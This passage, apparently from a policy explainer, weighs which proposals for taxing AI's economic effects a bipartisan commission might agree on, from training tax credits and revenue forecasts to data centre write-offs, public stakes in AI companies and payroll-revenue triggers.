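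Estimates so far suggest that a modest tax change would do limited damage to the economy. Lautz and colleagues oppose Warner's bill but calculate that it would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 per cent in the long run. They give no such estimate for Wyden's much larger package.

### Where the parties could agree

Tax credits for training would be the easiest recommendation to agree on, since they have sponsors in both parties and their cost is hard for voters to notice. The commission's members could probably also agree to publish several revenue forecasts, each with its own assumptions about growth and wages. Even that would be useful, given that Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square in July that he saw no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

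Ending some data centre tax breaks is possible but harder. Warner, Wyden and Lincicome all favour it, but Republicans restored the immediate write-off as recently as 2025, and it covers business equipment in general. Leddy found that experts of different politics want the tax system to be neutral but mean different things by it, so a commission could endorse neutrality unanimously and still disagree about what the law should be. The Tax Foundation means that every business should be able to write off its investments in full. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to change the write-off rules so that the tax system no longer favours machines over workers.

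Bernie Sanders and Trump could become unusual allies on public ownership of AI companies. Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them, and Trump said in June that he would discuss federal stakes with AI companies (CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). But a compulsory transfer of shares is a very different policy from a voluntary sale to the government.

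The members would almost certainly split over higher taxes on companies and investors, much as the 2010 debt commission did. Under the Senate text, a Democratic majority could still recommend Kelly's levy, the token tax or a higher corporate rate, but Trump could veto any law that followed. The members might get further by agreeing that Congress should commit to reconsidering the tax system if payroll tax revenue stayed, for example, 5 per cent below CBO's projection for two years. Democrats could accept this because they expect such a shortfall, and Republicans could accept it even if they don't. But unless the members also named the tax that would make up the shortfall, they would only postpone the argument until the government was already short of money.
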